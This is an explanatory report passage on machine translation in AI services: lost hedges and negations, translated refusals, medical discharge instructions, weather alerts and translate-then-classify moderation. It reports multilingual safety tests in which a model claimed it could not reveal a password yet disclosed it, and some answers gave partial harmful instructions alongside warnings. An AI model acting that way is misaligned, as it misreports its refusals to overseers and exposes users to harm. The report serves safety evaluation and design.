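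*Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) warns that a model might also add harmful material by expanding on a dangerous text after translating it. The paper contrasts this with a professional code of ethics that requires human translators to refuse material that could harm the public interest, such as text on weapon production. That rule suits translators who work for clients, but in a moderation system a refusal would leave the safety check without a translation to evaluate.

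### Keeping the original, passing on context and flagging failures

The simplest precaution is to store the original message and send it to the model with the translation. The model, or a human reviewer who knows the language, can then compare the two. Jha and colleagues' maternal-health assistant and ASHABot both keep the original in use, as described earlier.

Users can check it as well. *Using artificial intelligence based language interpretation in non-urgent paediatric emergency consultations* (2025) describes a test of a speech-translation app that once transcribed the English words "little one" as "Italy won", which ruined the French translation of a whole paragraph. Both speakers could read a live transcript in the language being spoken, which let them catch every misinterpretation caused by a misheard word or misunderstood syntax. A transcript cannot reveal a mistake made later,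 in the translation itself. To catch those mistakes, the helpline could repeat the medicine, the amount and the time of the last dose in Swahili and ask the parent to confirm them. It should build this message from fixed wording so that another translation does not add another error.

The second precaution is to tell the translator that the text is a health message, what the user wrote before, where the user lives and when the message arrived. A translator who knows the time of arrival is more likely to work out that "saa sita" means noon. Giving translators this kind of context helped in Haznitrama and Oh's subtitle experiment.

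*Understanding Acceptability of AI Triage Tools Amongst Underserved Populations* (2025) reports interviews with members of Bangladeshi communities in Birmingham about an AI triage tool. One participant feared that the tool would mistranslate a symptom described in dialect, and others worried that the translation would be too short to include the context. An operator can respond by telling the translator not to summarise, and to mark any word it doesn't recognise and leave it in the original language.

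The third precaution is to treat a failed translation as a separate result. The translation layer should report whether it translated the text, refused, returned nothing or had low confidence in the result. The system should send a refused or empty translation, along with the original text, to a person or to a guardrail that covers the original language. If the system drops the failed translation or passes it on as ordinary text, nobody will know that a message was lost.

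A list of English phrases is not enough to detect failed translations. *HaloGuard 1.0* compares the meaning of each output with 16 standard refusals in several languages, and discards highly repetitive outputs. A second model checks whether harmful requests kept their intent and detail, and rejects softened or summarised versions. In a pilot with Amharic, however, this check rejected 29 of 30 translations that manual review had found accurate. An operator who relied on it for live Amharic messages would send almost all of them to human reviewers.

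Limiting a second pass to uncertain cases can keep the workload manageable. Khullar and colleagues had the model classify each original message first. Only messages labelled "insufficient information" went to a second pass, which rewrote them in cleaned-up native script and used step-by-step reasoning. For messages in Latin letters, GPT-4o's recognition of emergencies rose from 64.3% to 69.3%, and Qwen3-80B's from 63.9% to 71.5%. The second pass handled 24% of GPT-4o's messages and 16% of Qwen3-80B's.

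When GPT-4o put every message through the second pass, it recognised only 51.7% of the emergencies written in Latin letters. It seems that cleaning up a message can remove the signs of danger or lead the model to dismiss them, which is another reason to check the original first. The selective method can also miss emergencies, because a message that the first pass labels "non-emergency" never gets a second look. A helpline could reduce that risk by searching the original Swahili for danger signs from a list, written by local health workers, that includes the dialect words and Latin-letter spellings parents use.

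## Translating hedges and refusals

When the helpline's model writes that the cause is "probably" a common virus, the translator has to find Swahili wording that sounds equally unsure. If the model declines a request, the parent has to be able to recognise the translation as a refusal. The hedge or refusal can depend on a single word or syllable, and the sentence usually still reads smoothly if the translator drops it.

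### How languages mark certainty

English marks certainty mainly with modal verbs, such as "may", "could" and "must", and with adverbs such as "probably". Other languages divide the work differently:

- **Modal verbs** often have several meanings. German "sollen" usually means "should", but "er soll krank sein" means "people say he is ill". A translator that writes "he should be ill" turns a rumour into something else entirely.
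- **Particles** are small words that colour a whole sentence. Adding "wohl" to the German for "that is a virus" makes it "that is probably a virus", but "wohl" can also mean "well".
- **Verb endings** can do the job of an English modal verb. In Turkish, "bitebilir" means "it could end" and "bitecek" means "it will end". The Korean ending "-(eu)l geoyeyo" covers both "will" and "will probably".
- **Evidentials** show where the speaker's knowledge came from. Turkish "düştü" means that someone fell. "Düşmüş" means the same, but adds that the speaker heard about it or worked it out afterwards. English "fell" fits both.

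Swahili speakers often hedge with "huenda", which means "perhaps" but can also mean "usually goes". It is weaker than "probably", so a translator might need a longer phrase, such as "kuna uwezekano mkubwa" ("there is a great possibility"), to keep the strength of the English.

These mismatches help explain how "could end" becomes "will end". If one form covers both meanings, the translator has to choose, and tends to pick the more common one. If a single short word or ending expresses the doubt, the sentence still reads fluently without it, so the reader has no reason to suspect that anything is missing.

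### Can automatic checks notice a lost hedge?

*ACES* (Amrhein, Moghe and Guillou, 2022) includes this error in a test of automatic quality metrics, the tools that score translations. The test has 36,476 items covering 68 kinds of translation problem in 146 language pairs. Each item contains a source sentence, a reference translation, a good translation and a wrong one. A metric passes an item if it scores the good translation higher than the wrong one.

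For the items on modal verbs, the researchers chose German sentences whose English versions contained "must", "may", "might" or "could". They produced the good translation with Google Translate, correcting the modal verb where necessary. They made the wrong translation by hand, deleting the modal verb or replacing it with one of a different strength. In one item, they replaced "could end" with "will end" in a sentence about a new regulation's effect on a freedom.

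Because the researchers planted these errors themselves, ACES cannot show how often a translator makes them. It shows only whether a metric would notice.

The 2022 paper gives no separate score for the modal-verb items. By elimination, they belong to a group of 10,489 "other" mistranslations, which also includes idioms translated word for word. Scores run from −1 to 1:

score = (items ranked correctly − items ranked wrongly) ÷ all items

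A score of 0.331, the average for this group in 2022, therefore means the metrics preferred the good translation about 67% of the time. In a second *ACES* paper, Amrhein, Moghe and Guillou (2023) repeated the test with the next year's metrics. The table converts some of the scores for "other" mistranslations into percentages. None of the named metrics needs a reference translation, so an operator could run them on live answers.

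| Metric | Good translation preferred, 2022 | Good translation preferred, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all metrics, with or without a reference | 67% | 68% |
| CometKiwi | 82% | 79% |
| MetricX-23-QE-c | Not tested | 87% |
| GEMBA-MQM, which uses GPT-4 | Not tested | 56% |
| Random scores | Not tested | 44% |

The one-point rise in the average is not evidence of progress. Moghe, Fazla and colleagues (2025) warn in *Machine Translation Meta Evaluation through Translation Accuracy Challenge Sets* against comparing the two years directly, because some metrics gave different results on about 7% of the items even though the metrics themselves had not changed. They suspect that the organisers prepared the text differently in the two years.

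GEMBA-MQM's low figure may also partly reflect ties, which ACES counts as failures, because a language model may give many translations the same score. When Moghe and colleagues instead measured the gap between the scores for the correct and incorrect translations, GEMBA-MQM did much better on most kinds of error. For an operator, though, a tie between "could end" and "will end" is still a missed error. The test also used GPT-4, which is several generations old, and a current model may do better.

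A live system faces a harder task than the one in ACES because it must decide whether a single translation is good enough without a better version to compare it with. Ideally, the metric would also identify which words are wrong. When Moghe and colleagues tested this, the best method had an F1 score of 26.9 out of 100, and it used a reference translation. Two methods that compared the translation only with the source scored 4 and 7.3.

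A metric that did well on the modal-verb items might still miss the helpline's lost "probably". The items cover modal verbs, not adverbs, and only translation from German into English. They also treat "may", "might" and "could" as equivalent, so they do not test small shifts in strength. The sentences come from a Wikipedia-based translation test set and a collection of paraphrases, not from helpline advice.

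Metrics detect larger losses more reliably. In 2022, they scored the complete translation higher about 86% of the time when the wrong one had dropped a whole phrase. A quality score may therefore be more useful for catching a missing refusal sentence than a missing "could".

### Lost and misplaced negation

Negation can be as easy to lose as a hedge. In Swahili, "siwezi" means "I cannot" and "naweza" means "I can". But a translator can also keep the negation and still get the meaning wrong:

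- **"Must not" becomes "need not".** The German "du musst nicht" looks like "you must not" but means "you do not have to". A word-for-word translation turns a ban into a choice.
- **"May not" loses its doubt.** "She may not need antibiotics" leaves the question open. "She does not need antibiotics" settles it.
- **A one-word answer reverses.** Suppose a parent asks, "So I shouldn't give her any more?" In English, "No" confirms that the parent should not. In Japanese, "iie" ("no") would normally reject the parent's statement, and so suggest giving more.

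An operator can avoid some of these errors by changing the English. "Do not give her any more" is safer to translate than "No", and "We do not know yet whether she needs antibiotics" is safer than "She may not need antibiotics".

ACES has no category for a deleted "not". Its closest items replace a noun with its opposite. On these, Amrhein and colleagues found that CometKiwi scored the good translation higher about 87% of the time from German into English, and about 85% from Korean and Spanish. BERTScore, which measures how closely a translation matches a reference, did so only about 30% of the time. The wrong translation was the reference with one noun changed, so it matched almost perfectly, while the good translation scored lower because it used different wording.

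The same weakness could affect back-translation. If a tester judges the back-translation by its overall similarity to the original English, a sentence that has lost only its "not" will look nearly identical. The tester should compare the negations directly, for example by checking whether each version tells the parent to give the medicine.

Neither ACES nor the later work on it measured how often current translators drop hedges or negations from AI answers. An operator can estimate this for its own service by asking bilingual readers, before they see the English, how certain each translated claim sounds and what it tells the user to do.

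### Direct and indirect refusals

"I cannot help with that" is a direct refusal. "You should not do that" is less direct, because it advises the user without saying what the assistant will do. An assistant can also politely offer something harmless without mentioning the request.

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how the form of refusals varied in a joint test by AI safety institutes and government offices from several countries. The testers gave two older open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, prompts in ten languages about privacy, crime, intellectual property and attempts to bypass safeguards. The models answered without a translation layer, so the test shows how refusals differ between languages but not how translation changes them.

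According to the report's summary, French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi answers avoided direct rejection because it would seem impolite. The evidence is strongest for Farsi. English refusals often began with "I cannot", while Farsi ones tended to explain first and refuse later, or never refuse explicitly. When asked about creating malware, one model called it unethical in English and offered information about ethical software development. In Farsi, it gave general information about software development and did not mention malware.

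The Farsi answers could also sound less certain. When asked about denying girls an education, the model firmly condemned the idea in English, but in Farsi it said that girls could benefit from education and disagreed only subtly. The evaluator rated the Farsi answer acceptable under the test's rules but noted that such answers could reinforce harmful beliefs. One person made all the Farsi observations.

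The support is thinner for the other three languages. The Korean chapter says that some refusals were not direct denials, but in its example, a question about whether trademark law is unfair to small businesses, neither the English nor the Korean answer is a refusal. A sample French refusal opens with "Je ne peux pas" ("I cannot"), which is as direct as the English. The Japanese chapter does not discuss the form of refusals.

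The Cantonese evaluation found some explicit refusals and two kinds of implicit refusal. In one, the model offered detailed legal or harmless alternatives without confronting the user. In the other, it told the user they could not or should not do what they had asked about. But the models rarely answered fully in Cantonese. One wrote half of its answers in English and 42% in Mandarin. The other wrote 43% in Mandarin and 42% in a mixture of Cantonese and Mandarin. The implicit refusals may therefore reflect the models' usual behavior more than Cantonese manners.

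One direct Swahili refusal began "Samahani, siwezi" ("Sorry, I can't"), but the LLM judge failed to recognise it as a refusal. Other Swahili answers gave part of the requested help before refusing. Answers in Cantonese, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu also sometimes combined a warning with partial or suggestive harmful instructions. If a translator softened the warning, readers would get the instructions with little caution attached.

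### When a refusal becomes advice

With pre-translation, the model usually refuses in English, and the translation determines how direct the refusal sounds in the user's language. A literal translation may seem rude, while a very polite one may not sound like a refusal. In the subtitle experiment described earlier, notes on the two cultures helped translators produce text that fit the social situation. The same notes might lead a translator to replace "I can't" with a gentle suggestion, so an operator should also instruct the translator to keep every refusal explicit.

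Suppose a parent asks the helpline about giving a child some leftover adult tablets. In these constructed examples, the second column shows in English what the parent would read in the translation:

| Model's English answer | What the parent reads | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| "I can't recommend the adult tablets." | "I can recommend the adult tablets." | A lost negation turns a refusal into advice |
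| "You must not split an adult tablet for her." | "You do not have to split an adult tablet for her." | A ban becomes a choice |
| "Instead of the adult tablets, ask a pharmacist for a children's medicine." | "Ask a pharmacist for the adult tablets or a children's medicine." | An indirect refusal becomes an offer of both |
| "I can explain what the tablets do, but I can't suggest a dose for a child." | "I can explain what the tablets do and suggest a dose for a child." | A partial refusal becomes consent |

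A reason can make a reversed refusal easier to spot. "I can recommend the adult tablets because they are too strong for her" makes no sense, and an attentive parent would probably question it. The third answer lacks this safeguard because only the words "instead of" express the refusal.

Translation can also turn a hedge into a refusal. If "I'm not sure which medicine this is" becomes "I can't discuss this medicine", the parent may stop asking, even though the helpline could have answered if the parent had sent a photograph of the label.

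### Protecting refusals and certainty from the translator

An operator can have native speakers write fixed refusal texts. The translator never handles these texts, so it cannot lose their negation, and the writers can look for wording that is polite and clear. Before launch, they should show each text to other speakers and ask what the assistant has agreed to do. If anyone thinks it has agreed to help, the text needs rewriting.

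A single fixed text for every refusal would lose the reason or ethical alternative that Vij and colleagues found in refusals in most languages. The helpline could write separate texts for its most common refusals, such as declining to suggest a dose or diagnose an illness. It would also have to choose which variety of each language to use. The Farsi evaluator noted that people may write to chatbots in informal Farsi, which differs substantially from the formal language of the test prompts.

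A second remedy is to have the model return a separate label with its answer ("answered", "partly refused" or "refused") that the system never translates. The system can use the label to select a fixed text. It can also have another model check whether the Swahili reads as agreement to the request. If it does and the label is "refused", the system withholds the answer.

The model should set the label when it writes the answer, because it can be hard to tell afterwards what counts as a refusal. The Korean reviewers often disagreed about answers that raised legal or ethical concerns without saying "I can't", and individual reviewers sometimes changed their minds. The middle category matters because a yes-or-no label would hide partial refusals.

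An answer labeled "refused" can still be unsafe. In one French test, a model said it could not reveal a password, then added that the password was not "Delta012", which was the actual password. A "refused" label would have matched the model's stated intention but omitted the disclosure. The output guardrail therefore still has to check the whole answer.

Explicit certainty levels help keep hedges from being lost in translation, as the label does for refusals. The model marks each important claim as "confirmed", "probable", "possible" or "unknown", and the system adds a matching phrase written by a native speaker. In languages that mark certainty on the verb, inserting a phrase into the sentence could produce bad grammar or a contradiction. A separate sentence, such as "We think this is likely, but we are not sure", is safer.

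This method suits short answers with one or two uncertain claims. In a longer answer, the reader could lose track of which sentence each level refers to. The levels also depend on the model's judgement, so if it marks a guess as "confirmed", the system will present the guess as a fact in every language.

Fixed texts are the simplest choice when the assistant refuses a request completely, but they need a trigger, which the label can provide. A partial refusal needs a fixed sentence for the part that the model declines and a translation for the rest. Certainty levels are worth the extra work where a user might act differently on a guess than on a fact. For the parent, the helpline could translate the advice about the virus and follow it with a fixed Swahili sentence saying that nobody has confirmed the cause. The parent would then know about the doubt even if the translator dropped "probably".

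## Translating warnings, doses and safety instructions

The most direct evidence on translated safety instructions comes from hospitals. Patients leaving a US emergency department are given discharge instructions, a written note on the diagnosis, the medicines to take, the follow-up visit and the symptoms that mean they should return. Staff usually write the note in English. Translating it is much like translating the helpline's answer for the parent, since both texts are translated from English and contain doses and danger signs.

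### Discharge instructions

Wu, Mackey and colleagues (2026), in *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*, compared the September 2024 public versions of ChatGPT-4, Microsoft Copilot and Google Translate. An emergency physician wrote four sets of instructions, based on real ones and each 65 to 109 words long, for abdominal pain, chest pain, a wrist fracture and vaginal bleeding in pregnancy. The tools translated each set into Albanian, Brazilian Portuguese and Vietnamese. One professional medical translator per language then scored the translations without knowing which tool had produced them.

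The translators scored fluency, the amount of information conveyed, meaning and severity, each from 1 to 5. Severity measures the harm an error could do, where 5 means no harm. The table shows the average of the four scores, with the number of instruction sets that could harm a patient in brackets.

| Language | ChatGPT-4 | Copilot | Google Translate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albanian | 3.75 (0 of 4) | 3.56 (2 of 4) | 3.19 (2 of 4) |
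| Brazilian Portuguese | 3.94 (0 of 4) | 3.69 (1 of 4) | 3.63 (1 of 4) |
| Vietnamese | 3.69 (0 of 4) | 3.63 (0 of 4) | 3.69 (0 of 4) |

The gap between ChatGPT-4 and Google Translate was statistically significant only for Albanian. The paper's summary mentions five potentially harmful errors, but its results by language add up to six sets, three from Copilot and three from Google Translate.

The translators also scored seven components of each text from 0 (dangerous) to 2 (accurate). The potentially harmful sets failed on two components, the abbreviations and the explanation of the diagnosis or test results. In Portuguese, the three tools did about equally well on medication instructions, follow-up and return precautions (the symptoms that mean a patient should come back). In Albanian, ChatGPT-4 did best on the diagnosis and follow-up, and Google Translate did worst.

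None of ChatGPT-4's 12 translations was harmful, but that is a small sample. If one in five of its translations were harmful, a set of 12 would still contain no harmful ones about 7% of the time. Its translations also had errors. In Albanian, it left "fetal" out of "fetal heart rate", and all three tools mistranslated "reassuring" in the chest-pain instructions.

That study had no human translations for comparison. Martos, Fields and colleagues (2025) included them in *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions*. They took 34 instructions that Seattle Children's Hospital had given to families in 2023 and 2024 and split them into 148 sections. Azure AI Translator (Microsoft's dedicated translator) and professional translators each translated the sections into four languages. Other translators scored the errors without knowing the source of each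 version. The table shows how often a text contained at least one error that could delay care, impair it or harm the patient.

| Language | Sections: machine | Sections: professional | Whole instructions: machine | Whole instructions: professional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 7% | 7% | 24% | 12% |
| Vietnamese | 41% | 14% | 82% | 38% |
| Simplified Chinese | 52% | 20% | 88% | 59% |
| Somali | 92% | 13% | 97% | 32% |

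In Spanish, the machine translations were about as safe as a professional's, and the difference for whole instructions could be due to chance. In Somali, almost every family would have received a faulty translation. The hospital had chosen a dedicated translation system partly because its informatics staff feared that a language model would invent content. The hospital could train the system further on its own documents in the other three languages, but the vendor did not offer this for Somali.

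Language models have done very well in Spanish. *Evaluating Spanish Translations of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (Carreras Tartak, Brewster and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 3.5's translations of 100 real notes from a Boston emergency department. Two physicians and two medical interpreters gave the translations an average of 5.0 out of 5 for both completeness and severity. They flagged one note for its translation of "concussion", then decided the term was acceptable. Results for Russian are weaker. *Beyond translation*, a 2026 review, cites a 2025 study in which GPT-4 translated about 89% of Russian sentences accurately and Google Translate about 80%. Up to 6% of the instruction sets contained potentially harmful errors.

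Older studies of Google Translate found the same differences between languages. Khoong and colleagues reported in 2019 that 2% of Spanish and 8% of Chinese instructions were potentially harmful. In *A Pragmatic Assessment of Google Translate for Emergency Department Instructions* (2021), Taira, Kreger and colleagues asked native speakers to explain 20 translated instructions back in English. The translations preserved the meaning in 94% of cases in Spanish, 67.5% in Farsi and 55% in Armenian. Only two people judged the Armenian translations, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 38% to 71%.

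None of these studies tested a model released in 2026 or included Swahili. Current models probably make fewer errors, but in the medical-question tests described earlier, which included 2026 models, half of the Swahili answers still had terminology problems. A helpline would need to run its own test before relying on machine translation for doses.

### Why a good average can hide a dangerous sentence

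In the Seattle study, the machine translations into Chinese averaged 4.23 out of 5 for adequacy, or how much of the information came across, but more than half of the sections contained an error that could affect care. Losing a single "not" barely lowers an adequacy rating, just as it barely lowers an automatic quality score.

Translations with the same average score can also differ in risk. In the 2026 study, Copilot's Portuguese translations and Google Translate's Vietnamese ones both averaged 3.69, but only the Portuguese ones included a potentially harmful set. The comparison is rough because different translators scored the two languages.

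Rare errors also add up over a long text. The Seattle instructions had about four sections each. Errors appeared in 7% of the Spanish sections, so roughly a quarter of the complete instructions would be expected to contain at least one, and 24% did. An error rate that sounds tolerable for a sentence may be too high for a full page of advice. The number of people affected also grows with the number of answers a service sends. If a helpline sent 1,000 answers a day and 1% contained a dangerous error, ten families a day would receive one of those answers.

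An operator cannot find dangerous translation errors by looking for difficult sentences. *Predicting Risks of Machine Translations of Public Health Resources* (Xie, Ji and colleagues, 2021) compared Google's Chinese translations of 185 World Health Organization articles with the organization's own translations. The clinically significant errors mostly involved common words with several meanings, such as "onset", "delivery" and "occasionally", rather than medical jargon.

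### Five ways an instruction fails

**Abbreviations.** "PCP" means "primary care physician" in a US hospital. Google Translate left it in English in its Albanian and Portuguese translations, and the translators said patients would not know from the other tools' versions which doctor to call. Google also replaced an English acronym for a condition with the correct Portuguese one, which patients would not recognise either. ChatGPT-4 sometimes added an explanation, which helped. The helpline's model might write "give ORS", meaning oral rehydration solution, a drink for children who have lost fluid. The operator should have the model write out such terms in full before translation.

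Medicine names, by contrast, should appear as they do on the product. The translators in the 2026 study wanted them left in English so that patients could find the product at a US pharmacy. The parent likewise needs the name printed on the packet. Taira and colleagues found an Armenian translation that told patients to take an "anti-tank missile" for pain instead of ibuprofen. A patient would notice that mistake, but probably wouldn't notice if the translation named another real medicine.

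The discharge studies give no separate rate for wrong numbers, but the helpline's dose limit shows how a translation can mislead even when the number is correct. In Swahili, "no more than four doses" is "si zaidi ya dozi nne". Without "si", it means "more than four doses". Missing words can also make a unit ambiguous. A teaspoon is "kijiko cha chai", but "kijiko" alone means a spoon, and a parent who used a tablespoon would give three times the dose. A program that compared only the numbers in the two versions would miss both errors.

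Times and dates cause trouble as well. In the pregnancy instructions, Google Translate rendered "dates" in Albanian as "appointments".

**Frequency words.** The English word "once", left untranslated on a Spanish medicine label, reads as "eleven". *Evaluating the Accuracy of Google Translate for Diabetes Education Material* (Chen, Acosta and Barry, 2016) cites a study that found errors in half of the labels that early translation software had translated into Spanish. In Swahili, "mara moja" means both "one time" and "immediately", so a parent could read "give the medicine once" as "give the medicine now". "Give one dose today, and no second dose" is longer but safer to translate.

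A translation can drop the negation in a command or attach it to the wrong thing. One English instruction told patients that their level of Coumadin, a blood thinner, was too high and that they should stop taking it. Google's Chinese version told them to stop taking soybean. A patient who followed the translation would keep taking the drug.

Translation can also merge two commands into one. In Farsi, "Do not blow your nose or put pressure on your facial fracture" became a warning not to "explode" the nose because that could put pressure on the fracture. The second prohibition became a reason for the first, so the translation lost the instruction not to press on the fracture.

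A conditional instruction, such as "if the fever lasts more than three days, go to a clinic", has a trigger and an action, and the reader needs both. Martos and colleagues give an example of losing each. In an asthma plan, the translation kept "I do not feel good" but omitted the advice to take rescue medicine. In instructions for after a heart procedure, the translation kept the advice to call the cardiologist but made the symptom that should prompt the call, limping, unintelligible.

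A one-word mistranslation can make a warning too narrow. The helpline tells the parent to go to a clinic if the child "becomes hard to wake or stops drinking". If the translation used "na" ("and") instead of "au" ("or"), a parent whose child had stopped drinking might wait until the child was also hard to wake. Giving each sign its own sentence, with its own instruction to go to a clinic, would avoid the problem.

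### "Watch" and "warning"

Emergency alerts depend on fixed terms whose everyday meanings overlap. In US weather alerts, a tornado watch means conditions could produce a tornado. A tornado warning means one is imminent or already happening, and people should take shelter immediately. A translator can choose a correct word for each term and still lose the difference in urgency.

This problem arose in human translation well before AI. *¿Aviso o Alerta?* (2022) surveyed 1,550 English speakers and 1,050 Spanish speakers in the United States. At the time, the National Weather Service translated "warning" as "aviso", a literal equivalent. According to NOAA, the service's parent agency, "aviso" sounds more like advice from a parent than an order to act. The Spanish word for "advisory", "advertencia", sounded more urgent than the words for "watch" and "warning", even though an advisory is less serious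 than a warning.

In the survey, 66% of English speakers and 38% of Spanish speakers correctly identified what a tornado watch means. The paper recommends "vigilancia" for "watch" and "alerta" for "warning". But a third of English speakers also failed, which suggests that better word choice will not be enough and that alerts should state the meaning outright. An explanation is also harder to mistranslate than a label. NYC Emergency Management's *Notify NYC* has a prepared message for a severe thunderstorm watch that explains that conditions are favourable for such storms and tells people to listen for possible warnings.

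### Automated weather translation in the United States

The National Weather Service has built its own translation system with the company LILT. *From Binary to Bilingual* (Trujillo-Falcón, Bozeman and colleagues, 2025) describes how the system grew out of a pilot in Puerto Rico, where bilingual forecasters had translated hurricane advisories by hand. The system drafted each translation, and forecasters corrected it. When a sentence came up again, the system reused the approved version. Translating an advisory had taken 45 minutes to an hour, but took 10 to 15 minutes in 2022 and 5 to 7 minutes in 2023.

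Specialists also built a glossary of preferred terms. The Puerto Rican forecasters called a thunderstorm a "tronada", a word that Cuban and Mexican staff did not recognise, so the national system uses "tormenta eléctrica".

The system can publish urgent warnings without human review. It reuses approved sentences where it can and translates the rest automatically. The translation carries a notice that it may contain errors and omissions and that the English version is the authorised one. This disclosure is honest, but it is of little use to someone who cannot read English.

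The service checks its translations by having a second model translate them back into English, then scores the results automatically. These scores can be misleading. The system's Spanish for "Tropical Weather Outlook" matched the human translation word for word, while its French said "forecast" instead of "outlook". Yet on COMET, a metric that estimates closeness in meaning, the French scored 0.94 and the Spanish only 0.72, because the Spanish back-translation used different English words from the original. Trujillo-Falcón and colleagues chose the phrase to illustrate the metrics, so an error rate can't be inferred from it.

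Automatic translation can also introduce errors after an agency publishes a correct translation. During Hurricane Beryl in 2024, Facebook automatically translated a Spanish post from the National Hurricane Center into English for some readers. It rendered the correct Spanish term for "storm surge" as "cyclonic dizziness".

According to *Weather Safety* (2026), a report by the US Congress's audit office (GAO), about a quarter of the National Weather Service's forecast offices were taking part in its AI translation project as of December 2025, and the project covered Spanish, Simplified Chinese, Vietnamese, French and Samoan. A later poster, Trujillo-Falcón, Bozeman and colleagues' *Introducing the National Weather Service Artificial Intelligence Language Translation Program* (2026), gives figures of 31 offices and up to 12 languages. The National Hurricane Center has officially issued AI-translated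 Spanish advisories since the 2025 season. The National Weather Service's *NWS Product Translations* page still labels the public website for the other translations "experimental".

Alerts sent directly to phones are more limited. The Weather Service issues these alerts in English and Spanish. Between December 2019 and December 2024, state and local authorities sent most of their alerts, which may include evacuation orders, only in English. This is partly because older transmission systems accept only basic Latin characters, so they cannot carry Chinese, and Spanish alerts have to avoid some accented letters.

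The National Weather Service's automated translation has also proved easy to interrupt. It stopped after the translation contract expired in March 2025, and Eos (2025) reported in late April that the agency had reinstated it. The revised contract had a smaller scope, according to Smart Cities Dive. Nextgov's *National Weather Service’s AI translation project lacks long-term plan, watchdog says* (2026) reports that the agency had allocated about $2.7 million to the project over four years but requested nothing for the 2026 financial year. Operators that rely on a translation layer for warnings need a backup plan in case it stops working.

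### Free translation, human review and templates

Free translation handles whatever the forecaster, doctor or model has written. A pre-approved template is a message that professionals have already translated and checked, with blanks for details such as a place or time. The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates US phone networks, has chosen templates for phone alerts. Under its *Emergency Alert System; Wireless Emergency Alerts* rule, phones store the templates in advance, so nothing needs translating during the emergency.

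The final version, set out in the FCC's *Wireless Emergency Alerts and the Emergency Alert System* (2026), covers 18 kinds of emergency in English, 13 other written languages and American Sign Language. The written templates have four blanks: the sending agency, the location, the time the danger should end and an optional web link. The phone shows the English text after the translation. Phone companies have until June 12, 2028 to comply, more than four years after the FCC adopted the plan. The FCC estimates that complying will cost them $39.9 million, according to MultiLingual, a language-industry magazine.

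The templates' blanks have no room for an escape route or a shelter's address. An authority could put those details on the linked page, but someone would still have to translate it. Templates therefore work best for short, predictable instructions, such as an order to take shelter.

Human review covers more situations but takes longer. Martos and colleagues report that hospitals sometimes get a professional translation within 90 to 120 minutes but more often wait several days. Reviewers also make mistakes. In the Seattle study, 13% to 20% of the sections that professionals translated into Chinese, Somali and Vietnamese contained an error that could affect care. In the 2016 diabetes study, a certified translator's Spanish version of "Take medicines the way your doctor tells you" scored worse than Google's for meaning and possible harm.

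| Method | Speed | Coverage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine translation without review | Near real time | Any message, in any language the translator supports | The reader is the first person who could notice an error |
| Machine draft with human review | 5 to 7 minutes for a hurricane advisory in the 2023 pilot | Any message, but only in languages with a reviewer on duty | Urgent messages wait for the reviewer |
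| Human translation | 45 minutes to an hour for the same advisory; often days for hospital notes | Any message, if a translator is available | Too slow for many emergencies |
| Pre-approved template | No translation delay when the message goes out | Only situations and languages prepared in advance | Slow to set up, with little room for detail |

In the Puerto Rican pilot, forecasters had one hour to correct each translation before the system published it automatically. This time limit prevents a missing reviewer from blocking a hurricane advisory. For a dose, the safer default is to hold the message until someone reviews it, because a late answer to a routine question does less harm than a wrong one.

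An operator could also send reviewers only the riskier texts. Xie and colleagues trained a program to predict from the English alone whether an article was likely to produce a faulty translation. In a small test, it caught about 88% of the error-prone articles but also flagged a third of the others. Missing about one error-prone text in eight would be too high a rate for dose advice.

Templates may cover much medical advice. Of the 34 Seattle instructions, 27 consisted entirely of standard phrases that staff had reused. A hospital could pay once for careful translations of those phrases and keep human translators for the personal notes. Taira and colleagues recommend that, until a note has a reliable translation, staff give the patient the English text, have an interpreter explain it aloud, and ask the patient to repeat the instructions in their own words.

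The helpline could divide its answer in the same way. As with fixed refusals, native speakers would write the Swahili for the dose limit and each danger sign in advance, and a health worker would approve it. The system would copy the number of doses into the template as a digit, so it would not need translating. The danger signs would be sent first. Only the explanation about the virus would be freely translated, because an error there is less likely to hurt the child. If the model recommended a dose that no template covered, the system would withhold the dose advice, send the danger signs immediately and pass the question to a Swahili-speaking nurse.

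## Screening content through translation

Moderation systems and guardrails often translate text only so that a filter can judge it. Suppose the helpline also runs a public forum where parents post in Swahili, and it wants to remove threats, abuse and dangerous medical advice. It could build the filter in three ways:

- A classifier reads the original post. This avoids translation errors, but someone must first have trained the classifier on labelled Swahili posts, and many languages have few of these.
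- Translate-then-classify uses an English classifier, which has far more training data behind it but can judge only what the translator passes on.
- An LLM judge reads the post, either in Swahili or in translation, and labels it according to written instructions. The helpline can change the instructions without retraining anything, but the language model may know little Swahili.

### How lost meaning lowers recall

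Recall is the share of harmful items that a filter flags. In translate-then-classify, it depends on the translator as well as the classifier:

recall = (share that stays harmful × share of those flagged) + (share that no longer looks harmful × false-alarm rate)

As an invented example, suppose that 93% of harmful posts keep their harmful meaning in translation, and that the classifier flags 90% of those and 5% of the rest. Out of 1,000 harmful posts, 930 still look harmful in English, and the classifier flags 837 of them. The other 70 now look harmless, and it flags three or four of them by mistake. The total is about 840, so recall is about 84%.

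The operator might have expected 90%, the classifier's score on English text. The table shows how recall changes if the false-alarm rate stays at 5%:

| Posts that stay harmful in translation | Flagged among those | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 93% | 90% | 84% |
| 98% | 90% | 88% |
| 93% | 95% | 89% |
| 93% | 100% | 93% |
| 75% | 90% | 69% |

If translation makes about 7% of harmful posts look harmless, even a classifier that catches every harmful translation will miss those posts. The last row is a pessimistic reading of the Korean suicide posts described earlier, where errors may have affected more than a quarter of the most dangerous posts. Not every such error would make a post look harmless, so the share missed was probably smaller.

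The formula also assumes that the classifier recognises harm as easily in translated English as in ordinary English, and that lost meaning is spread evenly. If a translator always misreads one slang word for a weapon, the filter may miss almost every threat that uses it, even though overall recall looks acceptable.

### Meta's comparison in 17 languages

*Translate, then Detect*, a September 2025 paper by Meta researchers, tested these designs on ten sets of online posts and comments that people had labelled as toxic or not. The translators were Meta's NLLB-200, three language models (GPT-4o, Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B) and a version of Llama with extra translation training. The eight classifiers were small open models, including one for English only, several for one other language each, and one for 102 languages.

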